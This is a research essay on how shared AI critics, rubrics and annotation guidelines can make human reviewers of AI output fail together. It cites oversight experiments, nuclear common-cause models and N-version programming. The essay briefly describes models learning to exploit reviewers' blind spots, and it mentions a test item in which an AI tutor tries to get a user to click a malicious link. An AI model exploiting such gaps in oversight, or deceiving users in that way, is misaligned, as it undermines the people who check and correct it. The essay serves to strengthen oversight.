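# Shared AI Critics, Rubrics and Guidelines as a Source of Correlated Errors in Human Oversight

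## What are AI critics, rubrics and annotation guidelines, and why might sharing them matter?

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge what those systems produce. A reviewer (the studies also use "rater", "annotator" or "labeler") reads an answer and scores it, or picks the better of two. Developers use some of these judgements in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict which answers reviewers will prefer, and then adjusts the AI system until its answers score well with the reward model. Other judgements serve as safety evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's thinking, describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Some of that evidence comes from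 people who try to make the system misbehave. When reviewers miss an error, training therefore rewards the system for it, and the safety case relies on a mistaken judgement.

Human reviewers miss many errors, and OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gave the examples of a bug in a large codebase and a factual error in a long essay. A model that learns from reviewers' judgements may learn to produce work that looks right but contains the errors they overlook. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental barrier to AI systems surpassing human level, so their approach does not rely on human overseers alone for sufficiently powerful systems. Scalable oversight usually refers to methods that use AI to help people judge work they could not reliably judge alone.

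The simplest help an AI can give a human reviewer is a written criticism. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to criticise summaries, and showed eight of these criticisms at a time to reviewers looking for flaws. Some summaries came from a model, some from people trying to write good ones, and some from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help, compared with 27% without it. They also rated the model's summaries lower, at an average of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. The extra criticisms were mostly sound, as the people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones. But the task was easy (OpenAI noted that a person needs only about ten minutes to evaluate such a summary),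 so the result is weak evidence about work that people cannot judge at all.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to programming in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their critic, CriticGPT, caught more planted bugs than paid human reviewers did. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the company was then beginning to integrate such critics into its RLHF reviewers' work.

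### One answer under review

Review starts from an annotation guideline, a set of written instructions with definitions and examples that tell reviewers how to judge answers. A rubric turns the guideline's general idea of a good answer into a list of weighted criteria. A critic is an AI model that reads the answer and points out possible flaws before the reviewer decides. Some systems add a verifier, an AI model that decides whether the answer meets each criterion. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a project that trains AI research agents, the verifier receives the request, the answer and a single criterion, and returns a whole number from 0 to 4, which the software divides by four.

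Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the total score as a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y)

Here x is the request, y the answer, cₖ the k-th criterion, wₖ its weight, and s the answer's score on that criterion. A criterion that nobody wrote has no term in the sum, so an answer can fail it completely without lowering its total score.

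An invented example shows how this can happen twice. Suppose a developer uses the same guideline, critic and rubric template for every task. The guideline is to reward answers that are correct, complete and clear, and the template instructs a model to list what a good answer to the request would contain. A man asks what to take for a sore knee. The AI system recommends ibuprofen, gives the dose and the daily limit, and mentions stomach upset. The rubric awards 5 points for a suitable painkiller, 3 for dose and limit, and 2 for common side effects, so the answer scores 10 out of 10. A company asks for a script that deletes accounts inactive for a year. The system writes tidy code that finds every account without a login in twelve months, handles database errors and deletes the accounts. The rubric awards 5 points for the right dates, 3 for error handling and 2 for readability, so the script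 also scores 10 out of 10.

Neither answer asks the user for the facts it depends on. The man takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and adding ibuprofen makes dangerous bleeding more likely. Some of the company's customers never log in because their own software connects for them, and the script deletes those customers. If the template had produced a five-point criterion for asking about such facts, each answer would have scored 10 out of 15.

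The critic might have pointed out the missing question, but the same critic reviewed both answers, and if it seldom objects when an answer fails to ask something, it will probably miss the problem in both. The format of its criticisms may contribute. CriticGPT attached each comment to a passage quoted from the answer, and a missing question has no passage to quote. Critics can find omissions in some settings, and most of the model-written criticisms in the experiment by Saunders and colleagues concerned things a summary had left out. But that model could compare the summary with the full source text, whereas the request about the knee doesn't mention warfarin.

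Of the two human reviewers, the doctor may think of blood thinners unprompted, and the engineer may think of automatic connections. If each worked without the rubric and critic and missed the problem, the two lapses would be mostly unrelated. When the rubric and critic guide their attention, the lapses may have a common cause, which is a single fault that makes several otherwise separate checks fail together.

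A tool made for one domain (a field of work in which people review AI output, such as medicine, code or law) can close such a gap in that domain. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) uses a rubric of 24 features for coding agents. AI models proposed the features from records of real conversations and coding attempts, and domain experts merged, split and refined them. One feature is acting on ambiguous requirements. That rubric would have given a reviewer a reason to object to the script, but it would not have protected the man with the knee.

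### Three kinds of sharing

"Sharing" covers three arrangements that people easily run together, and they do different harm.

Several reviewers of the same item may use the same critic, rubric or guidelines. A developer that asks three people to judge each answer hopes that two careful reviewers will outvote a careless one. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the same critic causes all three to err on the same items, the majority is right only 80% of the time, no more often than a single reviewer. This 9.6-point shortfall is the dependence penalty, the amount by which a committee's accuracy falls below what it would be if its members erred independently. Correlated errors are errors that fall on the same items, or in the same period, more often than independent errors would. For two judges, they are measured by excess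 joint error, which is how often both are wrong minus how often both would be wrong if their errors were independent. Two reviewers who each err on 10% of items would both be wrong on 1% of items if their errors were independent. If both are wrong on 6%, the excess joint error is 5 percentage points.

A reviewer and a critic may also share errors with each other. The reviewer can adopt the critic's mistakes, which counts as over-reliance when the reviewer would have judged the item better alone. Critics also learn from people. Saunders and colleagues pointed out that their critic's training data came from the same pool of labelers it then assisted, so anything the labelers tended to overlook could have passed to the critic and back to them. The critic may also have much in common with the system under review. Saunders and colleagues trained one model both to answer and to critique, and McAleese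 and colleagues started CriticGPT and ChatGPT from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model). Saunders and colleagues saw an advantage in joint training because the critic should recognise any mistakes that the answering model could in some sense recognise. By the same reasoning, a gap in what the answering model has learned is likely to be a gap in the critic.

The example of the knee and the script shows sharing across domains. The reviewers judge different items, so sharing doesn't make any of their votes less valuable. The danger is that reviewers in medicine and reviewers in code may start missing the same type of problem, possibly in the same month.

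Because AI ability is uneven, a system can surpass its reviewers in one field while reviewers in another still catch its serious errors, so human oversight might fail one domain at a time. If reviewers stopped catching serious errors in AI-written proofs three years before the same happened with medical advice, hospitals would have three years to learn from the mathematicians' trouble. Shared critics, rubrics and guidelines could delay these failures, since a good critic helps reviewers catch more errors in every field where it is used. They could also lead to simultaneous failure, in which AI systems begin to make errors that the shared critic misses and reviewers in several domains stop catching serious errors at about the same time. Both effects could occur together, making the failures later but closer together. Possibly neither would occur, if reviewers rely mainly on their own expertise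 or if the critic's weaknesses vary between fields as much as people's do. It is unclear whether three late failures in one month would do more harm than three early ones spread over several years.

At least one large laboratory has raised this general worry. For stress tests against misuse, Shah and colleagues recommend separating the red team, which attacks a system to find its weak points, from the people who build its defences, "to reduce the risk of shared blind spots".

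### How widely do developers share these tools?

Sharing is easy to find in automated grading. Shan and Shao arrange rubrics by how specific they are, from principles that apply to every request, to rubrics for one domain, to rubrics for a single request. Even rubrics written for a single request often share a template and the model that fills it in.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) uses one prompt to produce yes/no criteria for any user request, and the prompt includes the instruction "Only write rubrics you are confident about." A model that follows this instruction in every subject will tend to leave the criteria it is unsure of out of every rubric. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) prints a similar all-purpose prompt, with weights from 1 to 10. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) adds variety by having a model write criteria from several points of view, including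 those of a domain expert and an educator. But its expert template is generic and casts the model as a veteran of more than fifteen years in whichever field the request belongs to.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses the same method and the same two OpenAI models to write rubrics of 7 to 20 items for both medicine and science. The models worked from a reference answer to each question, which ties the criteria to the subject much more firmly than a request without one would. For example, a good reference answer about the knee would mention blood thinners. Some projects also reuse verifiers from earlier work. DEEPRUBRIC adapted its judging prompt from an earlier system, DR Tulu.

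Most of these are research projects. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes the training of a large general model. For tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing and open-ended questions, the model acts as its own critic and ranks pairs of its own answers. It uses a set of core rubrics throughout, further rubrics meant to stop the model from gaming its score, and rubrics that Moonshot's staff wrote for particular contexts. Mathematics and code are checked separately, using known answers and tests that run the code, so a fault in the core rubrics would not directly corrupt the rewards there. Moonshot also keeps updating the critic with results from the checkable tasks, which should make it more accurate but creates another link between domains. No human reviewer takes part in the ranking. The report shows that a developer has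 shared one critic across many kinds of task, but not whether people anywhere judge with such a critic's help.

Public evidence on human reviewers is thin, and the clearest case is still from 2024. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT, which they had trained on code, over a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". Most of those tasks did not involve code. When the critic raised a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the criticism in view, and in about a quarter of these cases the rating dropped substantially. So one critic has helped people across domains, at least in research. McAleese and colleagues also warned that critics might introduce "new consistent biases in labels". In its announcement that year, OpenAI did not say how many reviewers would work with critics, in which domains, or whether they would all use the same one.

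Beyond that, outsiders have little information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness. The indicator closest to annotation guidelines covers the instructions a developer gives to the people who produce its data. It belongs to a group of 34 indicators about the resources behind a model, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each met at most three of them. The average overall score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but some of the fall probably reflects a harder test, because Wan and colleagues had replaced more than half of the indicators and made several others stricter. None of the 100 indicators covers whether human reviewers work with an AI critic or how many domains one critic serves, so even if a developer scored full marks, outsiders might not be able to tell whether the doctor and the engineer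 were reading criticisms from the same model.

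## How can a shared tool make checks fail together even while it makes each one better?

When a reviewer scores an answer higher or lower than it deserves, the error can have several sources. A simple model splits it into three parts:

e = C + D + U

C is the part that reviewers in every domain share, for example because they all tend to overlook facts that a request leaves out. D is the part that reviewers in one domain share. For example, doctors might be too lenient about doses, and engineers about untidy code. U is personal noise, such as a lapse of attention. In the model, all three vary from answer to answer, independently of each other.

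Suppose n reviewers in one domain score the same answer and the developer takes the average. The variance of its error, which measures how widely the error spreads, is

Var(C) + Var(D) + Var(U)/n

Averaging more scores reduces only the noise. If a hundred doctors all forget to ask about blood thinners, their average score will be about as wrong as any one doctor's score.

A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent reviewers:

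n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two reviewers' errors on the same answer, which in this model is the share of the variance that comes from C and D. Ten reviewers with ρ = 0.4 count as 10/4.6, or about 2.2 independent ones. Hiring more of them hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.5 here. (The formula applies to averaged scores. For majority votes, the dependence penalty does a similar job.)

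A shared critic can raise ρ and still make every reviewer more accurate. In an invented example, the variances before the critic is introduced are 0.1 for C, 0.3 for D and 0.6 for U, so ρ is 0.4. The critic reminds doctors about doses and engineers about tidiness. It catches many lapses, but reviewers also pick up its blind spots, and the variances become 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. Each reviewer's error variance falls from 1 to 0.5, and the variance of a ten-person average falls from 0.46 to 0.32. But ρ rises to 0.6, so the ten now count as 1.6 independent reviewers. This effective number falls because it compares the panel with one of its own members, and the critic has improved the individual members more than the panel.

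Meanwhile, the correlation between a doctor's errors and an engineer's has risen from 0.1 to 0.4, so a larger share of the error in one domain also appears in the other.

### Common causes in nuclear safety

Engineers who assess nuclear power stations have long dealt with the same problem in machinery. Suppose a station has three pumps and needs only one to work. If each pump fails 1% of the times it is needed, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times.

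The beta-factor model adds a common cause. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes it in the *Internal Events* volume of its handbook for risk analysts. The model divides each pump's failure probability Q as follows:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

Each pump fails by itself with probability (1 − β)Q, and a common cause disables every pump in the group with probability βQ. If β is 0.1, all three pumps fail together about once in a thousand occasions, a thousand times as often as if they failed independently. Adding a fourth or fifth pump would barely change how often the whole group fails.

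The beta-factor model is crude because it leaves out causes that disable two pumps but not the third. For its own work, the NRC prefers the alpha-factor model, which uses past records to estimate the share of failure events that involved exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. The NRC says the beta factor may still be useful where information on common-cause failures is limited or unavailable. That seems to be the case for AI-assisted review, since there is no public record of reviewers' failures comparable to the NRC's record for pumps and valves.

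Analysts use the term "coupling factor" for anything that makes several components likely to fail from the same cause. The NRC's list includes similar hardware and design, maintenance and operational practices, and the environment. The NRC also lists inadequate procedures as a category of cause. Pumps from different factories can therefore fail together if one crew services them all from the same faulty manual. An annotation guideline is a written procedure like the manual, and a team that trains reviewers for several domains is like the crew.

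Buying different equipment does not always prevent shared failures. At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, the packing (the material that seals a pump's shaft) failed on both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps, which used similar packing despite their different power sources. Similarly, a hospital and a software company might choose different critics and still have the same gap in their checks because both critics use the same rubric template.

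The coupling between failures seems to weaken with distance. The NRC reviewed 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021 and found that only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. It now advises analysts to multiply their usual common-cause parameters by 0.1 when they model failures across units. By analogy, a shared critic may link a doctor's errors to an engineer's much less tightly than it links the errors of two doctors who read the same answer.

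That analogy deserves some caution. The NRC calls its review preliminary, and because its database records events unit by unit, the review may have missed some links between units. Two pumps of the same make also wear out at their own pace, whereas two copies of a critic are identical, and one faulty update can change both on the same day. On the other hand, a critic reviews very different material in medicine and in code, and a weakness that appears in one may never appear in the other.

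The NRC also warns analysts not to conclude that a common cause was unlikely just because operators test the other pumps after one fails and find that they work. Common-cause failures are rare enough that the other pumps would normally pass anyway. Similarly, if a critic misleads doctors, finding no problem when checking the engineers is only weak reassurance.

### Five domains and one shared fault

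Invented figures for five domains illustrate the tradeoff. A domain fails if its reviewers stop catching serious errors during a given year. Without shared help, each domain has a 0.10 chance of failing, independently of the others. With shared help, each has only a 0.02 chance of failing for reasons of its own, but there is also a 0.02 chance of a common fault that makes all five fail together.

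Shared help lowers the chance that at least one of the five domains fails from 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, to 1 − 0.98 × 0.98⁵, or about 11%. But it raises the chance that all five fail from 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, to about 2%, because the common fault is enough to make them all fail, whereas without shared help five independent failures must coincide.

| Domains that fail in the year | Without shared help | With shared help |
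|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 88.6% |
| One | 33% | 9.0% |
| Two | 7.3% | 0.4% |
| Three or four | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| All five | 0.001% | 2.0% |

The shared help makes each domain safer, cutting its chance of failing from 10% to about 4%. Roughly half of each domain's remaining failures now have a common cause, a share known as β in the beta-factor model. β is high partly because the help has removed most of the other failures. A developer could raise it just by fixing everything except the common fault.

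Whether this is a good trade depends on whether simultaneous failures do more harm than the same number of separate ones. If five failures at once do exactly five times the harm of one, only the expected number of failures matters, and shared help is better because it cuts that number from 0.5 a year to 0.2. If losing all five domains together does extra harm, shared help is still better with these figures until the extra harm exceeds that of about 15 single failures.

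The extra harm from checks failing together could be large where domains act as each other's backup or early warning. If oversight of medical advice fails while oversight of code holds, engineers can still check the software that hospitals rely on. A regulator with enough investigators for one crisis may not have enough for five. The extra harm could also be small, because a shared fault may need only one repair. A developer that discovers the critic's blind spot in medicine can then correct it everywhere. But the fault is harder to discover when no domain is still catching the errors that the others miss.

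The people who decide whether to use a shared critic may not bear the extra harm. A hospital that considers only its own patients gains from the shared critic as long as the common fault has a probability below about 8%, because its own risk then stays below 10%. Decision-makers in each of the other domains could reason the same way. Each choice would be sensible on its own, but together they would create a chance of almost 8% that everything fails in the same year.

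The 0.001% in the table rests entirely on the assumption that reviewers who work separately also fail independently. No one could confirm the figure by observation, because it corresponds to one year in 100,000. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli similarly argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates such software needs.

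### Do people fail independently when they work apart?

Software engineers once put much hope in the same assumption. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently.

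In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random test cases. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

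Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. Yet at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when their individual failure rates imply only about 126 if the failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Programs written far apart also failed together. One program from Virginia failed on 71 cases, and one from Irvine failed on all 71 of them too. By chance, the two would probably not have failed together even once.

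About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail when the computer rounds numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not just when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame, since an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities. They suspected some parts of a problem are harder for everybody, or that programmers share certain misconceptions.

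The experiment used one small task, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience outside their degrees (although the most experienced real-time programmer also wrote a version with several shared faults). Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers complained of inaccurate accounts of their work. They had claimed only that a system built from separate versions may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that separate versions are useless. Writing a program is also different from reviewing one, so we can infer little from the tenfold excess about how often two doctors will miss the same error. But the experiment does show that people who never confer can fail on the same cases far more often than they would by chance.

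Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had a mathematical explanation for how this can happen. They let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on an input x, so θ measures how hard that input is. If we pick two programmers at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)², because only the input connects them. Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is

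E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E stands for the average over inputs. Independence would give (E[θ])² alone. The excess is therefore the variance in difficulty, and failures are independent only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins under conditions that vary. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another, equally common, 60%. Overall each coin gives tails half the time, but both give tails on 26% of tosses instead of 25%, though neither coin affects the other.

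The same reasoning applies to reviewers. Suppose that a fifth of serious errors are of a hard kind, which reviewers miss 40% of the time, and that they miss only 2.5% of the rest. Each reviewer then misses 10% overall, but two reviewers both miss 3.25%, instead of the 1% expected if their misses were independent. The excess joint error is 2.25 percentage points even without a shared tool.

Programs can still fail together even when each performs well on average. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, programs fail on average only twice in 10,000 runs. Bringing the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take five versions if they failed independently, but it takes seventeen in their model. If most programmers fail on a particular input, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong on it. Such inputs therefore set a floor on the failure rate, however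 many versions are added.

### What a critic does to the hard cases

A critic changes which errors are hard to catch. In the reviewer example, suppose the critic points out 95% of serious errors clearly enough that reviewers miss only 1% of them. It doesn't flag the other 5%, and reviewers miss 70% of those because the lack of a flag reassures them. Each reviewer's overall miss rate falls from 10% to about 4.5%. A majority of three reviewers misses 3.9% of errors with the critic, compared with 7.2% without it.

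The aided panel loses its advantage only when panels reach thirteen members. Adding members helps an unaided panel catch errors that each member misses 40% of the time, but it doesn't help an aided panel catch errors that each member misses 70% of the time. A developer that pays three people to judge each answer would do better with this critic, even though the errors they still miss are heavily concentrated on the same items. But if the critic reassured reviewers about 15% of errors instead of 5%, a majority of three would miss almost 12% of all errors, which is worse than without the critic.

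A shared tool can also remove weaknesses that people already have in common. For instance, a rubric criterion about missing facts would help doctors and engineers alike. Knight and Leveson gave each program a different set of acceptance tests because a common set might have filtered out the same faults from all of them. They wanted to observe those faults, but a developer would want them removed. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models how debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse.

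Evidence from AI systems suggests that checks are still worth having when they are not fully independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the launch-interceptor experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. The programs shared a substantial number of failures, yet a majority vote among three of them cut average failures per million tests from 387 to 131.

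Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. In human review, the annotation guideline takes the place of the specification, so reviewers who follow the same guideline may fail together wherever it is unclear, even without an AI critic.

### What to compare shared help with

The five-domain example therefore overstated the advantage of separate reviewers. If each domain still has a 10% chance of failing without shared help, but one percentage point of that comes from a weakness common to all five, the chance that all five fail rises from 0.001% to 1%. Shared help then doubles the chance of total failure instead of multiplying it by 2,000. For shared help to be worse overall, a total failure would have to cause extra harm equal to about 30 single failures, up from about 15. If the common weakness had a probability of 2%, shared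 help would not increase the risk of total failure and would still prevent most single failures.

Nobody knows the real figure. Knight and Leveson's programmers all worked on the same problem, so their experiment is better evidence that two doctors share weaknesses than that a doctor and an engineer do. Differences in training and material probably make the shared part smaller across domains. But even a small shared part matters, because the chance of five independent failures in one year is tiny.

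It also matters whether people's shared weaknesses coincide with those of the AI system they review. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, adapts Eckhardt and Lee's model to a builder and a checker. Let b(x) be the chance that the AI system makes an error in situation x, and t(x) the chance that the checker misses such an error. If nothing but the situation connects the two, the proportion of situations in which an error escapes is

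E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The covariance is positive when the checker is weakest in the situations where the system errs most. Ghanem concedes that people share blind spots with one another, but argues that a person should share fewer blind spots with an AI system than another AI model would, because people and models learn differently. However, Ghanem warns that the person's judgment becomes less independent once they read a machine's verdict before forming a view. Ghanem's wider claim about AI systems that build, defend and test software is presented as a hypothesis, since nobody has measured all three roles together.

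If Ghanem is right, a critic could improve reviewers on average and still let more errors through. For example, half of all situations might be familiar to an AI system, which errs in 2% of them, and half unfamiliar, where it errs in 18%. Unaided reviewers miss 20% of errors in both groups, so errors escape in 2% of all situations. A critic with the same gaps as the system might lower the miss rate to 2% in familiar situations but raise it to 24% in unfamiliar ones. The average miss rate across situations would fall from 20% to 13%, so the critic would do well in a test that spread planted errors evenly across situations. But the system's own errors would escape in about 2.2% of situations, up from 2%.

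Reviewers may struggle to notice this themselves. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) asked people which of two boxes contained more dots, then let them revise their answers after hearing from a virtual adviser. Some participants never learned whether they had been right. Without that feedback, people can judge an adviser's reliability by how often it agrees with them when they are confident. This works reasonably well when the adviser's errors are independent of theirs, but it leads them to overrate an adviser that makes the same mistakes they do. Reviewers would likewise put too much trust in a critic that overlooks the same problems they do.

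A fair test of shared help would therefore compare reviewers who have it with similar reviewers who don't, including any weaknesses those people already share. It would use errors the AI system actually makes and count both how often each domain fails and how often several fail together.

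## Do reviewers take over the mistakes of the AI that helps them?

A critic can object to something that is fine or miss a real error. A reviewer can catch a false objection by checking the passage it concerns, but has to find a missed error unprompted.

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues recorded how programmers used CriticGPT's comments when reviewing code with known bugs. The programmers were contractors from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data and reported a median of five years' Python experience. Each review typically took about fifty minutes. Some of the programmers started from a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. They often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, but less often reworded one or added their own.

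The results fit this behaviour. Teams of a contractor and CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors alone and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone. But they caught only about as many real bugs as CriticGPT did alone.

The contractors removed many of the critic's false objections but seldom caught bugs it had missed. This doesn't establish over-reliance, because contractors working alone caught fewer planted bugs than the critic and might not have found the ones it missed. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could put consistent biases into labels. To test this, researchers need to compare how often people are right with and without the AI's help on the items where the AI is wrong.

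### Showing a verdict or only the evidence

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) made this comparison at Google DeepMind. Raters recruited through the crowdwork site Prolific checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker did the same task by searching the web, selecting quotations, reasoning about each claim and giving a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict.

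The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of unaided raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters beat the AI by 71.3% to 60.5%. Using the raters' votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%. (This figure may be slightly flattering, as Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on the same sentences.)

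Ten separate groups of about 70 people each then judged sentences on which the AI had low confidence. One group had no help from the AI, and the other nine each saw a different selection of its work. The table shows seven of those nine, and "no clear change" means the difference from the unaided group could easily be due to chance.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
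|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | More accurate (79.3%, up from 71.3%) | No clear change (64.0%, compared with 61.5%) |
| Verdict | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | More accurate (86%) | Less accurate |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | More accurate (84%) | Less accurate |
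| Opposing arguments, as in a debate | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters therefore relied too much on the AI when its verdict came with reasoning or a confidence score, even though the interface warned them in several places that the material could mislead them. The forms of help that did the most good when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, so they brought no clear gain overall.

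Evidence without a verdict was the only form of help that clearly raised overall accuracy. Jain and colleagues repeated that condition with 264 people to get enough votes per sentence. When they used these votes for the 280 hard sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest, accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%.

Perhaps the evidence did little harm because it was often sound. Jain and colleagues counted the AI as wrong whenever its verdict was wrong, but an AI can find the right quotation and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Evidence might mislead people more when the search goes wrong, for example if the AI retrieves nothing that mentions the key fact.

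The benefit of evidence also disappeared as raters gained practice. In a later round with the same pool, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Evidence no longer improved their accuracy on hard sentences, and the AI's full output, including its confidence, now made raters less accurate overall. Some weaker raters may have dropped out between rounds, but either way the later group knew more, and a wrong AI verdict does more damage to people who would otherwise have been right.

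### Help on questions that people usually get wrong

The same reasoning may explain a milder result in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,886 questions from nine sources. The tasks included reading long stories, answering graduate-level science questions and spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI assistant. The model was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and the unaided group had 420 participants.

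A smaller group saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model had low confidence. Xu and colleagues compared results on 122 of these questions. Individual accuracy was 38.3% with the suggestions and 28.4% without them. The model alone scored 37.7%.

When the model was right, the suggestions raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. When it was wrong, accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that may be chance. Xu and colleagues call this pattern over-reliance, partly because participants adopted the AI's suggestion 61% of the time even when the model was wrong. But these participants did no worse than people working alone, so the result doesn't show over-reliance in the stricter sense of giving up a better judgement. They had few correct answers to give up, because unaided people got only about a fifth of these questions right.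 In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, unaided people were right on about three-fifths of the items the model got wrong.

Xu and colleagues also tried subtask delegation. GPT-5-mini broke each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, and left the others to a person. It then combined all the answers into a final one. This worked well when a question consisted of separate facts to look up, but failed badly on deception.

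In one conversation about gardening, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. Participants were supposed to say whether the tutor's behaviour was suspicious. GPT-5-mini turned the task into ten questions about topics such as removing weeds, choosing groundcover and keeping cats away, and did not include a question about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

The final answers were wrong on all 17 deception questions, which came from three datasets, while the majority of unaided people was right on nine. The sample is small, and a score of zero is odd because about a third of the conversations in those datasets were innocent. Even a model that always answered "not suspicious" should have got some right, so perhaps the combined answers didn't address the question at all. Still, the same omission occurred in all three datasets, and the participants had little chance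 to repair it because the form directed their attention to other questions.

### Do helped reviewers make the same errors as the model?

The largest of these experiments is in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). Its tasks are closer to the oversight of AI systems, with 3,957 items from eight datasets in six domains. For example, raters decided whether a household robot should carry out a task, whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, and which of two replies a user had preferred. In total, 416 raters on Prolific made 35,613 judgements. Three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer became the committee's answer.

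Some committees worked without AI help. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short rationale. The interface put the candidates in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence to discourage raters from simply following the model. A third set of committees used a version of subtask delegation with Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

Committees were about as accurate with Sonnet's help (61.7%) as without it (62.5%). With help, their accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points on the items Sonnet got right but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items it got wrong.

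For a person and a model judging the same items, the excess joint error is

C = P(both wrong) − P(person wrong) × P(model wrong)

where P is the proportion of items. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the items and unaided committees on 37.5%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 13.0% of the items. In fact both were wrong on 22.0%, so C was 9.0 percentage points. The same arithmetic gives the figures for helped committees.

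| | Committees working alone | Committees helped by Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right overall | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Committee right when Sonnet is right | 76.2% | 83.5% |
| Committee right when Sonnet is wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% | 27.6% |
| Both wrong if errors were independent | 13.0% | 13.3% |
| Excess joint error | 9.0 points | 14.3 points |

The formula also shows what the extra overlap costs. The proportion of items on which a committee corrects the model is

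P(person right) × P(model wrong) − C

If both accuracies stay the same, each percentage point added to C lowers the share of items corrected by one percentage point. Unaided committees corrected Sonnet on 12.7% of the items (about 500), while committees with Sonnet's help corrected it on about 7.1% (about 280).

Dividing C by the standard deviations of the two kinds of error gives their correlation:

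C / √(h(1 − h) × m(1 − m))

where h is the committee's error rate and m the model's. This comes to about 0.39 without help and 0.62 with it. Shi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini on the part of the data that they set aside for testing. By this measure, a committee with Sonnet's help was about as independent of Sonnet as another company's AI model was. It was also about as useful for correcting Sonnet, since Gemini was right on 7.9% of the test items while Sonnet was wrong.

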